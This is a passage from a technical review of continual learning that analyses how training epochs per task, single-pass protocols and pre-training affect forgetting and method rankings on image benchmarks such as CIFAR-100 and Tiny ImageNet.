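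The results with the larger memory are less regular. GEM drops to 29% at up to 30 epochs and then recovers to 41% at up to 70, so the gap is widest in the middle of the range. A smooth effect of training length would not produce this pattern. Variation between runs is a likelier cause, but the published figures don't include the spread over repeated runs.

Early stopping makes the lower rows harder to interpret. With limits of 20 epochs or more, training on a task ended after ten epochs without improvement, so a model that stopped after 25 epochs would have received the same training under a limit of 30, 50 or 70. This may partly explain iCaRL's flat scores, and it means GEM's decline cannot be matched to a known number of epochs.

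Even the one-epoch row involves several passes over each task's data. In the survey's standard procedure, copies of the model first train on the new task with several learning rates, and the main run uses the best one. If the method then learns the task too poorly, the procedure weakens the method's protection against forgetting and trains again. The method's settings can therefore differ from row to row.

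If forgetting here means the drop from the accuracy just after learning, the relation between average accuracy and forgetting from the first section implies that GEM with the smaller memory had an accuracy of about 48% on newly learned tasks at five epochs and about 39% at up to 70. About half of its 16-point fall in average accuracy therefore came from extra forgetting, and the other half from lower accuracy on newly learned tasks. That accuracy was also about 39% at one epoch, but forgetting was almost four times as high at up to 70 epochs.

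Overfitting may explain part of the loss. An unprotected network in the same survey averaged 97% accuracy on its training images and 49% on validation images. Farajtabar and colleagues point to another mechanism that could weaken GEM, which relies on the gradient of the loss on stored examples. Once the network fits those examples well, that gradient shrinks towards zero and the constraint carries little information about the old tasks. Their sweep showed no such decline for A-GEM, which uses the same kind of gradient, but it used two tasks on digits, where there was less accuracy to lose.

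No task recurs in either of these sweeps. In *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) studied long sequences in which classes recur. They drew two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random for each of 1,000 tasks, and varied the number of epochs and the batch size. They used plain SGD without a replay buffer, and blocked updates to the outputs of classes absent from the current task.

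As the number of gradient steps per task increased, accuracy first rose, because the network learned more than it forgot, and then fell. Lesort and colleagues call this the learning-forgetting trade-off, and note that the best number of epochs may change with the length of the task sequence. The theory for noisy or slightly conflicting tasks also predicts that training to convergence on each task is too much, although it does not require tasks to recur.

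The classes recur, so the result is weak evidence about data that arrive only once. Each class appears in one of every five tasks on average, or about 200 times in the sequence. If each task contains all the images of its two classes, even one epoch per task amounts to about 200 passes over each image. The experiment varies how long the network trains on the same data each time they appear, but the network has repeated access to the data in every condition.

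### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues tested their stability bounds on two benchmarks. On Split CIFAR-100, they trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ten tasks of ten classes for 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 epochs per task. They kept the initial learning rate at 0.1, ran each setting with three random seeds, and compared a constant rate with the two decaying schedules from their theory.

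The shortest training generally produced the least forgetting, though not necessarily better accuracy. Both decaying schedules produced less forgetting than the constant rate. When the decay continued across tasks, forgetting stayed close to zero at every training length, but average accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules. Zheng and colleagues found similar overall trends on Split MiniImageNet, with 20 tasks of five classes and a ResNet-18, so the pattern does not depend on one network or one dataset.

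Under continuous decay, the network can learn little after the first task, because the learning rate at update $k$, counted from the start of the run, is $0.1/k$. With 3,550 updates per task, a budget Zheng and colleagues use in a related test, the second task would begin at a rate of about 0.00003.

The sweep has no run below ten epochs, so it cannot show how few epochs are too few. It also measures forgetting as the rise in test loss, while most benchmarks use the drop in accuracy. Longer training tends to make a network more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, and each confident mistake adds a lot of loss. Forgetting measured by loss can therefore grow even when the number of correct answers barely changes.

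The older sweeps consistently show that long training can increase forgetting, at least for methods such as GEM and plain SGD. Their accuracy results are more definite. GEM's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet clearly peaks at five epochs, but Zheng and colleagues tested only higher epoch counts.

Training for more epochs increases both the number of updates the network makes and the number of times it sees each example. Zheng and colleagues separated the two in a further test, although they designed it for another purpose. They fixed the number of updates at 3,550 per task and varied the number of training images from 500 to 4,500, so the network saw each image in the smallest set nine times as often as each image in the largest. The gap between training and test loss shrank as the number of images grew, both right after learning a task and at the end of the sequence. More repetition thus goes with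 more overfitting even when the number of updates is the same. The smaller sets also contain less variety, however, so repetition may not be the only cause.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) instead varies the amount of data per task and makes a single pass through it. A small fully connected network learned six tasks from Split CIFAR-100 or permuted MNIST in batches of 128, without replay. Forgetting rose sharply with the amount of data per task and then levelled off. Since no image was repeated, training length can affect forgetting without repetition. A larger task gives the network more updates in which to move away from what it learned on earlier tasks. The effect can appear after few updates, since a whole CIFAR-100 task in this set-up supplies only about 39.

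In the single-pass experiment, forgetting also increased with the number of classes that two tasks did not share, and more data made it larger. It increased with the distance in the sequence between two similar tasks as well. The plateau does not mean that additional epochs would be harmless, because repeated images, unlike new ones, give the network no new information.

Some recent experiments vary how a method uses its epochs. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) adds a second training phase to existing methods. The model first learns the new classes, then trains under a penalty that keeps it close to both its old and new knowledge. The experiment uses Split CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting, with iCaRL and LUCIR, a later method that also stores examples. The scores are average accuracies in per cent.

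| Epochs | iCaRL | LUCIR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, without the second phase | 70.21 | 79.89 | 9.7 |
| 10 + 50 | 72.39 | 80.91 | 8.5 |
| 50 + 50 | 72.36 | 79.92 | 7.6 |
| 10 + 10 | 69.88 | 72.59 | 2.7 |
| 50 + 10 | 68.41 | 69.15 | 0.7 |

Three of these runs use 60 epochs per task, but LUCIR's accuracy ranges from 69% to 81% across them. Its lead over iCaRL nearly disappears when the 60 epochs are split as 50 + 10 but remains when they are split as 10 + 50. The total epoch count therefore does not fully describe a training protocol when a method has several phases. All of these runs use far more than one epoch per task.

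For language models, *FOREVER* (2026) varies the number of epochs over the replay memory instead of the task data. At each replay event, the model trained on its stored examples for one, two or four epochs. More epochs slightly improved retention of earlier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off, and two epochs became the default. Repeating old examples carries a different risk from repeating new ones, because it pulls the model towards earlier tasks instead of away from them.

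### When the ranking of methods changes

In the sweeps described so far, the number of epochs mostly affects the size of a method's lead. In a 2025 study, it also reverses the order of some methods. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) compares six training methods on networks of financial transactions, with 1, 2, 5 and 10 epochs per task. The model is a graph convolutional network, which classifies each point in a network using information from its neighbours.

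The comparison covers unprotected training, EWC, LwF, GEM and two other methods that penalise changes to important weights. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes, without using labels. Topology-aware Weight Preserving (TWP) also accounts for how much each weight matters for capturing the graph's structure.

On the Elliptic dataset, the model separates legitimate from illicit transactions as the data change over 49 time steps. The researchers treated each step as a task in one version and grouped the steps into seven tasks in another. Scores are micro-F1 averaged over all tasks at the end of training, times 100. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every example has one label.

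| Method | 7 tasks, 1 epoch | 2 | 5 | 10 | 49 tasks, 1 epoch | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 83.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| EWC | 89.0 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| LwF | 89.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| MAS | 89.2 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| TWP | 89.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 87.7 | 73.6 |
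| GEM | 88.6 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 89.5 |

With seven tasks, MAS ranks first at one epoch per task and last at ten, while GEM rises from fifth to first. With 49 tasks, unprotected training ranks first at one epoch, MAS at two, and GEM at five and ten. Whether a researcher would recommend GEM for this problem could therefore depend on how many epochs they tested.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for fully reversed ones. When training increases from one epoch per task to ten, 11 of the 15 pairs change order in the seven-task version, for a tau of −0.47. In the 49-task version only four do, for a tau of 0.47.

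The reversals are weaker evidence than they appear. In the seven-task version, the five protected methods lie within 0.6 points of each other at one epoch, so a small random change could reorder them. The study doesn't report how much these scores vary across repeated runs, and the 49-task results look noisy, with TWP scoring 88 at five epochs and 74 at ten. Legitimate transactions also heavily outnumber illicit ones, so a model that called everything legitimate would get a high score. The table does show that when methods are this close, their ranking at one epoch count is an unreliable guide to their ranking at another.

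The same study also has a class-incremental benchmark, based on an IBM transaction dataset, in which each of eight tasks adds one laundering pattern. GEM has the best average at every epoch count. Its lead over the runner-up grows from 0.9 points at one epoch to 6.5 at five, and GEM's score then declines at ten.

With unprotected training on the IBM data, average performance was 0.125 at both one and ten epochs, the score of a model that gets one of eight tasks right and fails the others. Forgetting was zero at one epoch because the model had learned almost nothing, and 0.98 at ten epochs because it had learned each task and then lost it. In runs with five epochs, forgetting within a task stayed fairly low for a few epochs and then jumped.

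Other training choices can reorder methods in a similar way. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) fixed training at 20 epochs per task on CIFAR-100 and three epochs per task on four datasets of small greyscale images. They varied how much of a ResNet-18 was trained, from only the last of its eight blocks to the whole network, and compared five methods, including EWC, LwF and GEM, over 11 task orders per dataset. The average tau between the rankings at different depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. The rankings differed most between training the fewest layers and training all of them.

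The two findings plausibly share a cause. Extra epochs and extra trainable layers both give the network more opportunity to move away from the weights that solved earlier tasks, and methods differ in how well they control that movement. Analyzing LwF more closely on Fashion MNIST, Iordache and colleagues found that update size and forgetting both increased with the number of trainable layers. Their evidence for ranking changes is broader than the evidence from the epoch sweeps, since it covers five datasets and many task orders. However, their network started from random weights, so the frozen layers never learned anything. Freezing layers of a pre-trained model, the more common practice, could have a different effect.

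Rankings can also change at a single epoch per task. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, combined small batches, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a high initial learning rate that shrinks after each task. With plain SGD on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, one epoch each, this combination raised average accuracy from 40.4% to 59.9%, above EWC (42.7%), experience replay (46.9%) and A-GEM (50.7%).

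The comparison changed again when the other methods got similar settings. The results on 20 tasks of rotated digits at one epoch per task were as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy, ordinary settings | Average accuracy, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 46.3 | 70.8 |
| EWC | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| A-GEM | 55.3 | 71.1 |
| Experience replay | 69.2 | 78.2 |

EWC scored 2 points higher than plain SGD under ordinary settings and 9 points lower with the recipe. Experience replay ranked first in both cases.

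Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. For a network that has converged on task 1, the forgetting caused by task 2 is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H_1\,\Delta w,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights during task 2 and $H_1$ describes how steeply the loss on task 1 curves around the solution. The recipe reduces both. In a two-task test on permuted digits, the weights moved a distance of 73 with the recipe and 178 without it, and forgetting was 1.6 points against 19.4. At a constant learning rate, additional epochs give the weights more time to travel, so training length and learning rate affect forgetting through the same quantity.

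An epoch sweep with a fixed learning rate therefore doesn't compare short and long training fairly. In Karpel and Soudry's theory, the best step size halves when the number of steps per task doubles. Zheng and colleagues kept their initial rate at 0.1 from 10 to 100 epochs, which may have made the longest runs forget more than they would have with a rate chosen for their length. De Lange and colleagues' procedure searches for a new rate on each task, but it chooses the one that best fits the new task, regardless of how much the model forgets.

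## Existing methods retested with one pass over the data

Each epoch sweep covers only a few methods. Li and colleagues compared many more, but at only two training lengths. They implemented 19 published methods in LibContinual, reproduced the scores from the original papers, and then reran the methods with one epoch and batches of 10 images.

They count repeated access to task data among three hidden assumptions that make methods look better than they would be in practice. The other two concern memory and how classes are grouped into tasks. Benchmarks rarely count everything a method stores, and a task usually contains similar classes, such as vehicles.

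### The LibContinual retest

To reproduce the published results, Li and colleagues took the buffer size, learning rate and backbone (the network that turns an image into features) from each original paper and used five random seeds. Most scores came within two points of the published ones. The single-pass runs cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, graffiti, origami and other renderings of 200 object classes.

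The study reports the two sets of results separately. The table below pairs the CIFAR-100 results for the 12 methods whose reproduction used ten tasks of ten classes and a class-incremental test. It leaves out methods designed for single-pass streams. Some original papers report final average accuracy and others average incremental accuracy, so the measure varies between rows, but both results in a row use the same one.

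| Method | Starts from | Measure | Reproduction | One pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Random weights | Average incremental | 44.88 | 13.53 | −31.4 |
| EWC | Random weights | Final | 10.95 | 5.27 | −5.7 |
| iCaRL | Random weights | Average incremental | 63.67 | 19.74 | −43.9 |
| WA | Random weights | Final | 51.62 | 9.52 | −42.1 |
| L2P | Pre-trained | Final | 82.85 | 79.07 | −3.8 |
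| DualPrompt | Pre-trained | Final | 83.22 | 76.22 | −7.0 |
| CODA-Prompt | Pre-trained | Final | 85.33 | 81.73 | −3.6 |
| RanPAC | Pre-trained | Final | 91.83 | 88.14 | −3.7 |
| InfLoRA | Pre-trained | Final | 86.54 | 82.96 | −3.6 |
| MoE-Adapters | Pre-trained | Final | 78.91 | 79.42 | +0.5 |
| RAPF | Pre-trained | Average incremental | 85.53 | 80.74 | −4.8 |
| SD-LoRA | Pre-trained | Average incremental | 91.63 | 88.73 | −2.9 |

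This report has not yet described several of the retested methods. WA stores old images and, after each task, rescales the output weights of the new classes so that the model does not favor those classes. RanPAC passes pre-trained features through a fixed random layer and compares the result with a prototype of each class. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA add small trainable matrices to a frozen network. MoE-Adapters and RAPF start from CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with text.

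Three of the four methods that start from random weights lose between 31 and 44 points. The fourth, EWC, loses less because its score in the reproduction was already near 10%, the most a model can score if it recognises only the last ten of 100 classes.

The pre-trained methods lose 3 to 7 points, except MoE-Adapters, which gains half a point. Because the scores are high to begin with, a drop of a few points is a large relative increase in errors. RanPAC misclassifies 8.2% of the test images in the reproduction and 11.9% after one pass, about 45% more errors.

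The ranking of the six pre-trained methods with final accuracies also changes, with DualPrompt dropping from fourth to last and MoE-Adapters rising from last to fourth. Three of the 15 pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. One of those reversals is weak evidence of a real change, since MoE-Adapters leads L2P by only 0.35 points after one pass and L2P's standard deviation is 1.2.

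Single-pass scores on the other datasets show the same gap. On ImageNet-R, every method that starts from random weights scores below 8%, while the eight pre-trained methods in the table score between 63% and 87%. On Tiny ImageNet, BiC, which stores old images and corrects the network's bias towards new classes, scores 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

EWC scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 in every run, which is chance level, the score of a model that gives the same answer for every image. Its average incremental accuracy is higher, at 35.9%. If the ten classes arrived in five pairs, a model that gave one fixed answer at every step would average only 22.8%, so EWC must have done better than chance earlier in the sequence.

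### Settings that may differ between the two sets of runs

A clean comparison would change only the number of passes. Li and colleagues describe the reproduction in some detail, but for the single-pass runs they report only the number of epochs and the batch size, so it is unclear whether other settings also changed.

| Setting | Reproduction | Single-pass runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task split | Ten tasks of ten classes for the 12 methods above; 2 to 50 tasks for others | Not stated |
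| Replay buffer | 2,000 images for iCaRL, 10,000 for WA, none for the other ten | Not stated |
| Backbone | ResNet-32 from random weights; a vision transformer or CLIP for pre-trained methods | Stated only as pre-trained or from scratch |
| Learning rate | As in the original papers | Not stated |
| Epochs and batch size | Not listed | 1 epoch, batches of 10 |
| Retuning for one pass | Does not apply | Not stated |

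The datasets match. The reproduction table does not name CIFAR-100, but the published scores it lists for L2P and MoE-Adapters are their CIFAR-100 scores. Pairing the results means assuming that the other settings were also the same.

Buffer size could greatly affect iCaRL's score. In the study's separate memory experiment, iCaRL's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 MB of memory to over 90% with 100 MB. Its single-pass score on CIFAR-10 is 42.8%, but without the buffer size, we can't tell how much accuracy it lost by training for one epoch.

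Learning rates chosen for long training may also work poorly for a single pass. Many multi-epoch schedules start with a high rate and lower it only after a set number of epochs, which a one-epoch run never reaches. Pre-trained methods are sensitive to these choices too. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) tuned L2P and selected learning rates from about 0.0009 to 0.0025, depending on the benchmark, along with 15 or 25 epochs and batches of 48 to 128 images. The original L2P experiments used 0.03. If Li and colleagues kept the old settings for batches of 10, some methods may have lost accuracy that tuning would have recovered.

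The first table omits five methods because their reproduced and single-pass scores come from clearly different setups. GPM, TRGP and API limit or redirect updates that would disturb features from earlier tasks. Their reproduced scores on CIFAR-100 are 74%, 78% and 81%, and their single-pass scores are about 13%. The reproduction supplied the task for each test image, and the single-pass test almost certainly did not. On CIFAR-10, which has two classes per task, the three methods score 27% to 29%, below the 50% a model would get by guessing if it knew the task. The apparent 60-point drop on CIFAR-100 therefore combines a change of protocol with a harder test. For BiC and LUCIR, the reproduction used larger tasks, including a first task of 50 classes for LUCIR.

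ER-ACE, the related method ER-AML, and OCM, which trains the network to keep more information about each image, were already single-pass methods. They provide a rough check on the comparison because their protocol should be the same in both sets of runs, so their scores should not drop.

| Method | Reproduction | One pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 26.04 | 24.71 | −1.3 |
| ER-AML | 18.07 | 21.67 | +3.6 |
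| OCM | 43.91 | 41.20 | −2.7 |

These changes may come from the task split, since the reproduction used 20 tasks of five classes for ER-ACE and ER-AML, or from some other undocumented setting. They cannot come from the number of epochs, and random variation is a less likely cause because the single-pass scores vary by less than a point across runs.

The check shows that scores in this study can differ by one to four points even when the number of passes stays the same, and most of the losses among pre-trained methods are about that size. The retest is therefore strong evidence that methods trained from random weights lose most of their accuracy with one pass, but it cannot measure the small losses of pre-trained methods precisely.

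The study also labels OCM as pre-trained in the single-pass results, although the reproduction lists it with a ResNet-18. Its scores suggest the label is a mistake. OCM reaches 41% on CIFAR-100 but 2% on ImageNet-R, far below every other method with that label. If OCM started from random weights, it is the best method without pre-training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the gap between methods with and without pre-training is smaller than it appears from the labels.

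### Why pre-trained methods lose little

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of pre-trained methods to the small number of weights they adjust, which lets them converge in one pass. Their memory figures complicate this explanation. L2P trains about 123,000 weights, including the output layer, compared with 473,000 in the ResNet-32 that iCaRL trains. But MoE-Adapters trains 4.1 million, almost nine times as many as iCaRL, and its score does not drop when it is limited to one pass.

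*Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (Yu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) introduced MoE-Adapters, which keeps CLIP frozen and adds small trainable modules. This method has a much better starting point because CLIP can classify images without any training on them, by comparing an image's features with those of each class name. On CIFAR-100, CLIP scored 65.9% this way before the first task began. With ten tasks, the trained method reached 77.5%, so continual learning contributed less than 12 points. The model could still score about 66% even if a single pass taught it nothing.

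Starting from CLIP does not by itself prevent forgetting. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model without protection against forgetting, its accuracy was 53.2% after ten tasks and 18.9% after 50, below its accuracy before fine-tuning. Their method was much less sensitive to the amount of training. On a sequence of 11 datasets, going from 1,000 to 3,000 updates per task raised final accuracy from 85.0% to 87.4% but lowered accuracy on datasets the model had not yet trained on from 68.9% to 67.4%.

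Prompt methods also used less repetition to begin with. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021), which introduced L2P, used five epochs per task on CIFAR-100, for the same reason Buzzega and colleagues gave for training longer. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) used 20 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet-R so that the model would converge on each task. Both papers used batches of 128, so on a task of 5,000 images, five epochs give about 200 updates and 20 epochs about 800. A single pass in batches of 10 gives 500.

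If the reproduction followed the original settings, L2P made more updates in the single-pass run than in the multi-epoch run, though each update used fewer images. CODA-Prompt made about a third fewer updates with a single pass, and iCaRL made over 80% fewer.

The output layer also needs protection. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a frozen pre-trained network with only a trainable output layer ended at 17.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The accuracy was this low because training on new classes still lowered the outputs for old ones. The prompt methods in *CODA-Prompt* avoid this by setting the outputs of all past classes to negative infinity while the model trains on a new task. This requires knowing which classes belong to earlier tasks, which may not be possible in a stream without clear boundaries.

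The pre-training data may also resemble the test classes. Many of these vision transformers were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs covering many of the animals, vehicles and household objects in CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Janson and colleagues suggest that a model pre-trained on a large and varied dataset may already capture most of what the benchmarks test. In that case, a model that sees the task data only once has already seen similar images many times.

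Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. It used five datasets in sequence: CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, clothing images, house numbers and letters. ER-ACE, trained from random weights, ended at 85.9%, close to RanPAC's 87.1% and well above CODA-Prompt's 71.5%. When they shuffled the classes, so one task could mix digits with dogs, RanPAC fell to 58.0% and ER-ACE only to 82.7%.

The study does not report how many epochs this experiment used, so its results cannot show what happens in one pass. L2P's score of 64.7% is far below the 81.1% that Janson and colleagues list for it on the same five datasets, so at least some of the pre-trained scores may depend on the implementation. Still, pre-trained models' advantage on CIFAR-100 does not carry over to every kind of data.

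*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method based on DualPrompt that does its repeated training before the stream begins. It trains the prompts on a large dataset for three epochs, and further warm-up epochs brought no significant improvement. The paper recommends an extra adaptation step when the warm-up data differ strongly from the stream, so this method also relies on some resemblance between the two.

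### Class means on frozen features

If pre-trained features already separate the classes, a learner may not need gradient updates. Janson and colleagues tested this with a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. For each class, they stored the mean feature vector of its training images. As in iCaRL, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean.

If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $n_k$ the number of images of class $k$ so far, a learner can compute the mean one image at a time:

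$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \frac{1}{n_k}\big(h(x) - \mu_k\big).$$

After one pass, the running mean for each class equals the ordinary mean, whatever the order of the images. A second pass would leave it unchanged, so the method scores the same under single-pass and multi-epoch protocols. Adding new classes doesn't change the means of old ones, so the model loses no stored knowledge, though accuracy on an old class can still fall because there are more classes to confuse it with.

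Janson and colleagues compared this baseline on four benchmarks with L2P, which used the same pre-trained model. The joint score comes from a model that trained on all classes together. CORe50 shows the same 50 objects in different surroundings, and the learner sees one set of surroundings at a time.

| Benchmark | Class means, no training | L2P | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 83.70 | 83.83 | 90.85 |
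| CORe50 | 83.23 | 78.33 | Not reported |
| Five datasets | 79.84 | 81.14 | 93.93 |
| ImageNet-R, ten tasks | 55.56 | 61.57 | 79.13 |

The baseline matches L2P on CIFAR-100 and beats it on CORe50. On ImageNet-R it scores 6 points below L2P and more than 23 below joint training, so there is more for a method to learn. Janson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks for pre-trained methods should use data that differs from the pre-training data.

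Trained methods compare less favourably with the baseline after a single pass. On CIFAR-100, the baseline scores 83.7%, higher than seven of the eight pre-trained methods that Li and colleagues tested with one pass. The exception, RanPAC, is itself a refinement of class means on frozen features. On ImageNet-R, all eight beat the baseline, with L2P and DualPrompt at about 63% and CODA-Prompt at 69%. These scores come from different implementations, and the pre-trained weights may differ, so small gaps mean little. But a high single-pass score on CIFAR-100 is not evidence that a method has learned much from the stream.

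RanPAC's score drops by 3.7 points even though its class statistics, like the class means, do not depend on the number of passes. Its original version also fine-tunes the network on the first task, and limiting that phase to a single epoch could explain the drop.

In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also estimated the covariance of the frozen features (how much each one varies and which ones vary together) and corrected for it when measuring the distance to each class mean. Their learner saw each image once, while the rival methods had no limit on training time within a task. The sequence started with two classes and then added one at a time.

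The single-pass learner reached 86.8% on CIFAR-100, against 89.4% for the best competing method, an improved version of RanPAC. Across seven datasets, it beat the best competing method on three, tied on one and lost on three. Its largest lead was 9.8 points, on photographs of car models, and its largest deficit was 4.5 points, on ImageNet-R.

Prompt methods performed very poorly on these long sequences. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that prompts learned from only two classes do not help tell later classes apart, whereas prompts learned from 20 or 50 classes may be more general. The ten-class tasks in the LibContinual reproduction suit prompts better in this respect. A method whose score drops only slightly on those tasks may therefore drop more on a stream that introduces classes one by one.

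Many prompt methods keep a pool of prompts and select some for each image. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) reports that this selection often fails to match prompts consistently to image content. The paper's alternative uses a single prompt for all images and an output layer based on cosine similarity. During training it uses only the classes in the current batch, much as ER-ACE does for new examples, so it needs no task boundaries. This method performed strongly with far fewer trainable weights. Like the class-mean results, this suggests that much of the accuracy in single-pass prompt learning comes from the frozen model.

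### Random features without pre-training

Prabhu and colleagues also asked whether networks that start from random weights learn useful features in a single pass. They replaced the network with a fixed random transformation of the pixels. Their method, RanDumb, draws random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ before it sees any data and turns each image $x$ into

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\big[\cos(\omega_1 \cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_1 \cdot x),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_D \cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_D \cdot x)\big].$$

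The dot product of two such vectors approximates $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, a similarity that is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. RanDumb keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $S$ for all classes, and assigns a test image to the class with the smallest distance

$$(\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top S^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k).$$

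The method also adds a small constant to the diagonal of $S$ to keep the inverse stable. It stores only means and covariances, not images, so the order of the classes does not affect the result.

In the main comparison, each task had one class and every method made a single pass over the data. The strongest competing method was PEC, which trains a separate small network for each class and stores no images. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained for one epoch on all classes in random order.

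| Dataset | RanDumb | PEC | Experience replay, 500 images | All classes mixed, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.3 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 40.6 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| miniImageNet | 17.7 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 25.3 |

RanDumb beat every continual method on three of the four datasets. EWC, LwF, A-GEM and DER all scored about 1% on CIFAR-100, which is chance level. RanDumb's margin over PEC is small, though. RanDumb also uses the mirror image of each image, and without the mirror images its CIFAR-100 score falls to 26.9%, compared with 26.5% for PEC.

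On CIFAR-100, removing the random transformation and working on raw pixels lowers RanDumb's accuracy from 28.6% to 19.0%, while removing the covariance correction lowers it to 12.0%. Much of RanDumb's accuracy therefore comes from its classifier, which many of the trained networks lack. The result still reflects poorly on those networks, since a learned feature extractor should be better than a random one.

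On CIFAR-100, RanDumb still beat replay methods without heavy data augmentation when tasks were larger and buffers were small. With ten tasks of ten classes and 1,000 stored images, the best of these methods reached 26.0%. RanDumb also beat a distillation method similar to LwF, which stored no images but could train on each task without limit and ended at 24.6%.

Replay methods do better when they can store more. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on 1,000 stored images reached 61.2%, above RanDumb's 55.6%. In the LibContinual results from Li and colleagues for a single pass over CIFAR-100, ER-ACE scored 24.7% and iCaRL 16.2%, both below RanDumb, but OCM reached 41.2%. That version of OCM stored 5,000 images, while the one in the comparison by Prabhu and colleagues stored 500 and scored 19.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, ER-ACE scored 20.6%, well above RanDumb's 11.6%.

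Learned features are better when networks train for many epochs and can store images. WA's final accuracy of 51.6% in the LibContinual reproduction is 23 points above RanDumb's. Prabhu and colleagues limit their claim to single-pass learning with few stored images, and they offer no theory of why networks learn such poor features in that setting. Forgetting cannot be the whole reason, because even the network that trained on all of CIFAR-100 in random order, with no change of task, reached only 33.0% after one epoch, 4.4 points more than RanDumb.

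## Whether low single-pass scores come from forgetting or from too little training

Networks trained from random weights lost most of their accuracy in the single-pass retest by Li and colleagues. We cannot tell from the final scores alone whether these networks learned each task and then forgot it, or never learned the tasks properly. This ambiguity was Buzzega and colleagues' main objection to single-pass testing in 2020, and it is why they trained for 50 or 100 epochs per task on everything except digit images.

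Buzzega and colleagues also criticized earlier comparisons in which GEM, A-GEM and several other methods had beaten experience replay (ER) with about 1,000 examples per task. They thought that such tests reward sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples, which is different from resisting forgetting. When they lifted the limit on examples, these methods no longer beat ER consistently.

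### One epoch against fifty

To examine the problem directly, they repeated part of their comparison with one epoch per task. Their reference, joint training on all classes at once, reached 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.4% on Tiny ImageNet after one epoch. With 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 92.2% and 60.0%. The table compares the class-incremental scores of ER and DER++ after one epoch with their scores after the same longer training.

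| Dataset and buffer | ER, one epoch | DER++, one epoch | DER++ lead | ER, many epochs | DER++, many epochs | DER++ lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 images | 37.6 | 41.9 | 4.3 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 2.8 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 3.0 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 500 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 9.4 |
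| Tiny ImageNet, 5,120 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 39.0 | 11.6 |

With 500 stored images on CIFAR-10, ER scores 11.5 points below joint training when both train for one epoch, and 34.5 points below when both train for 50. Learning the classes in sequence therefore lowers the score three times as much when training is long. But the one-epoch score is also low because joint training itself scores 35.5 points lower after one epoch than after 50, a drop unrelated to the sequence.

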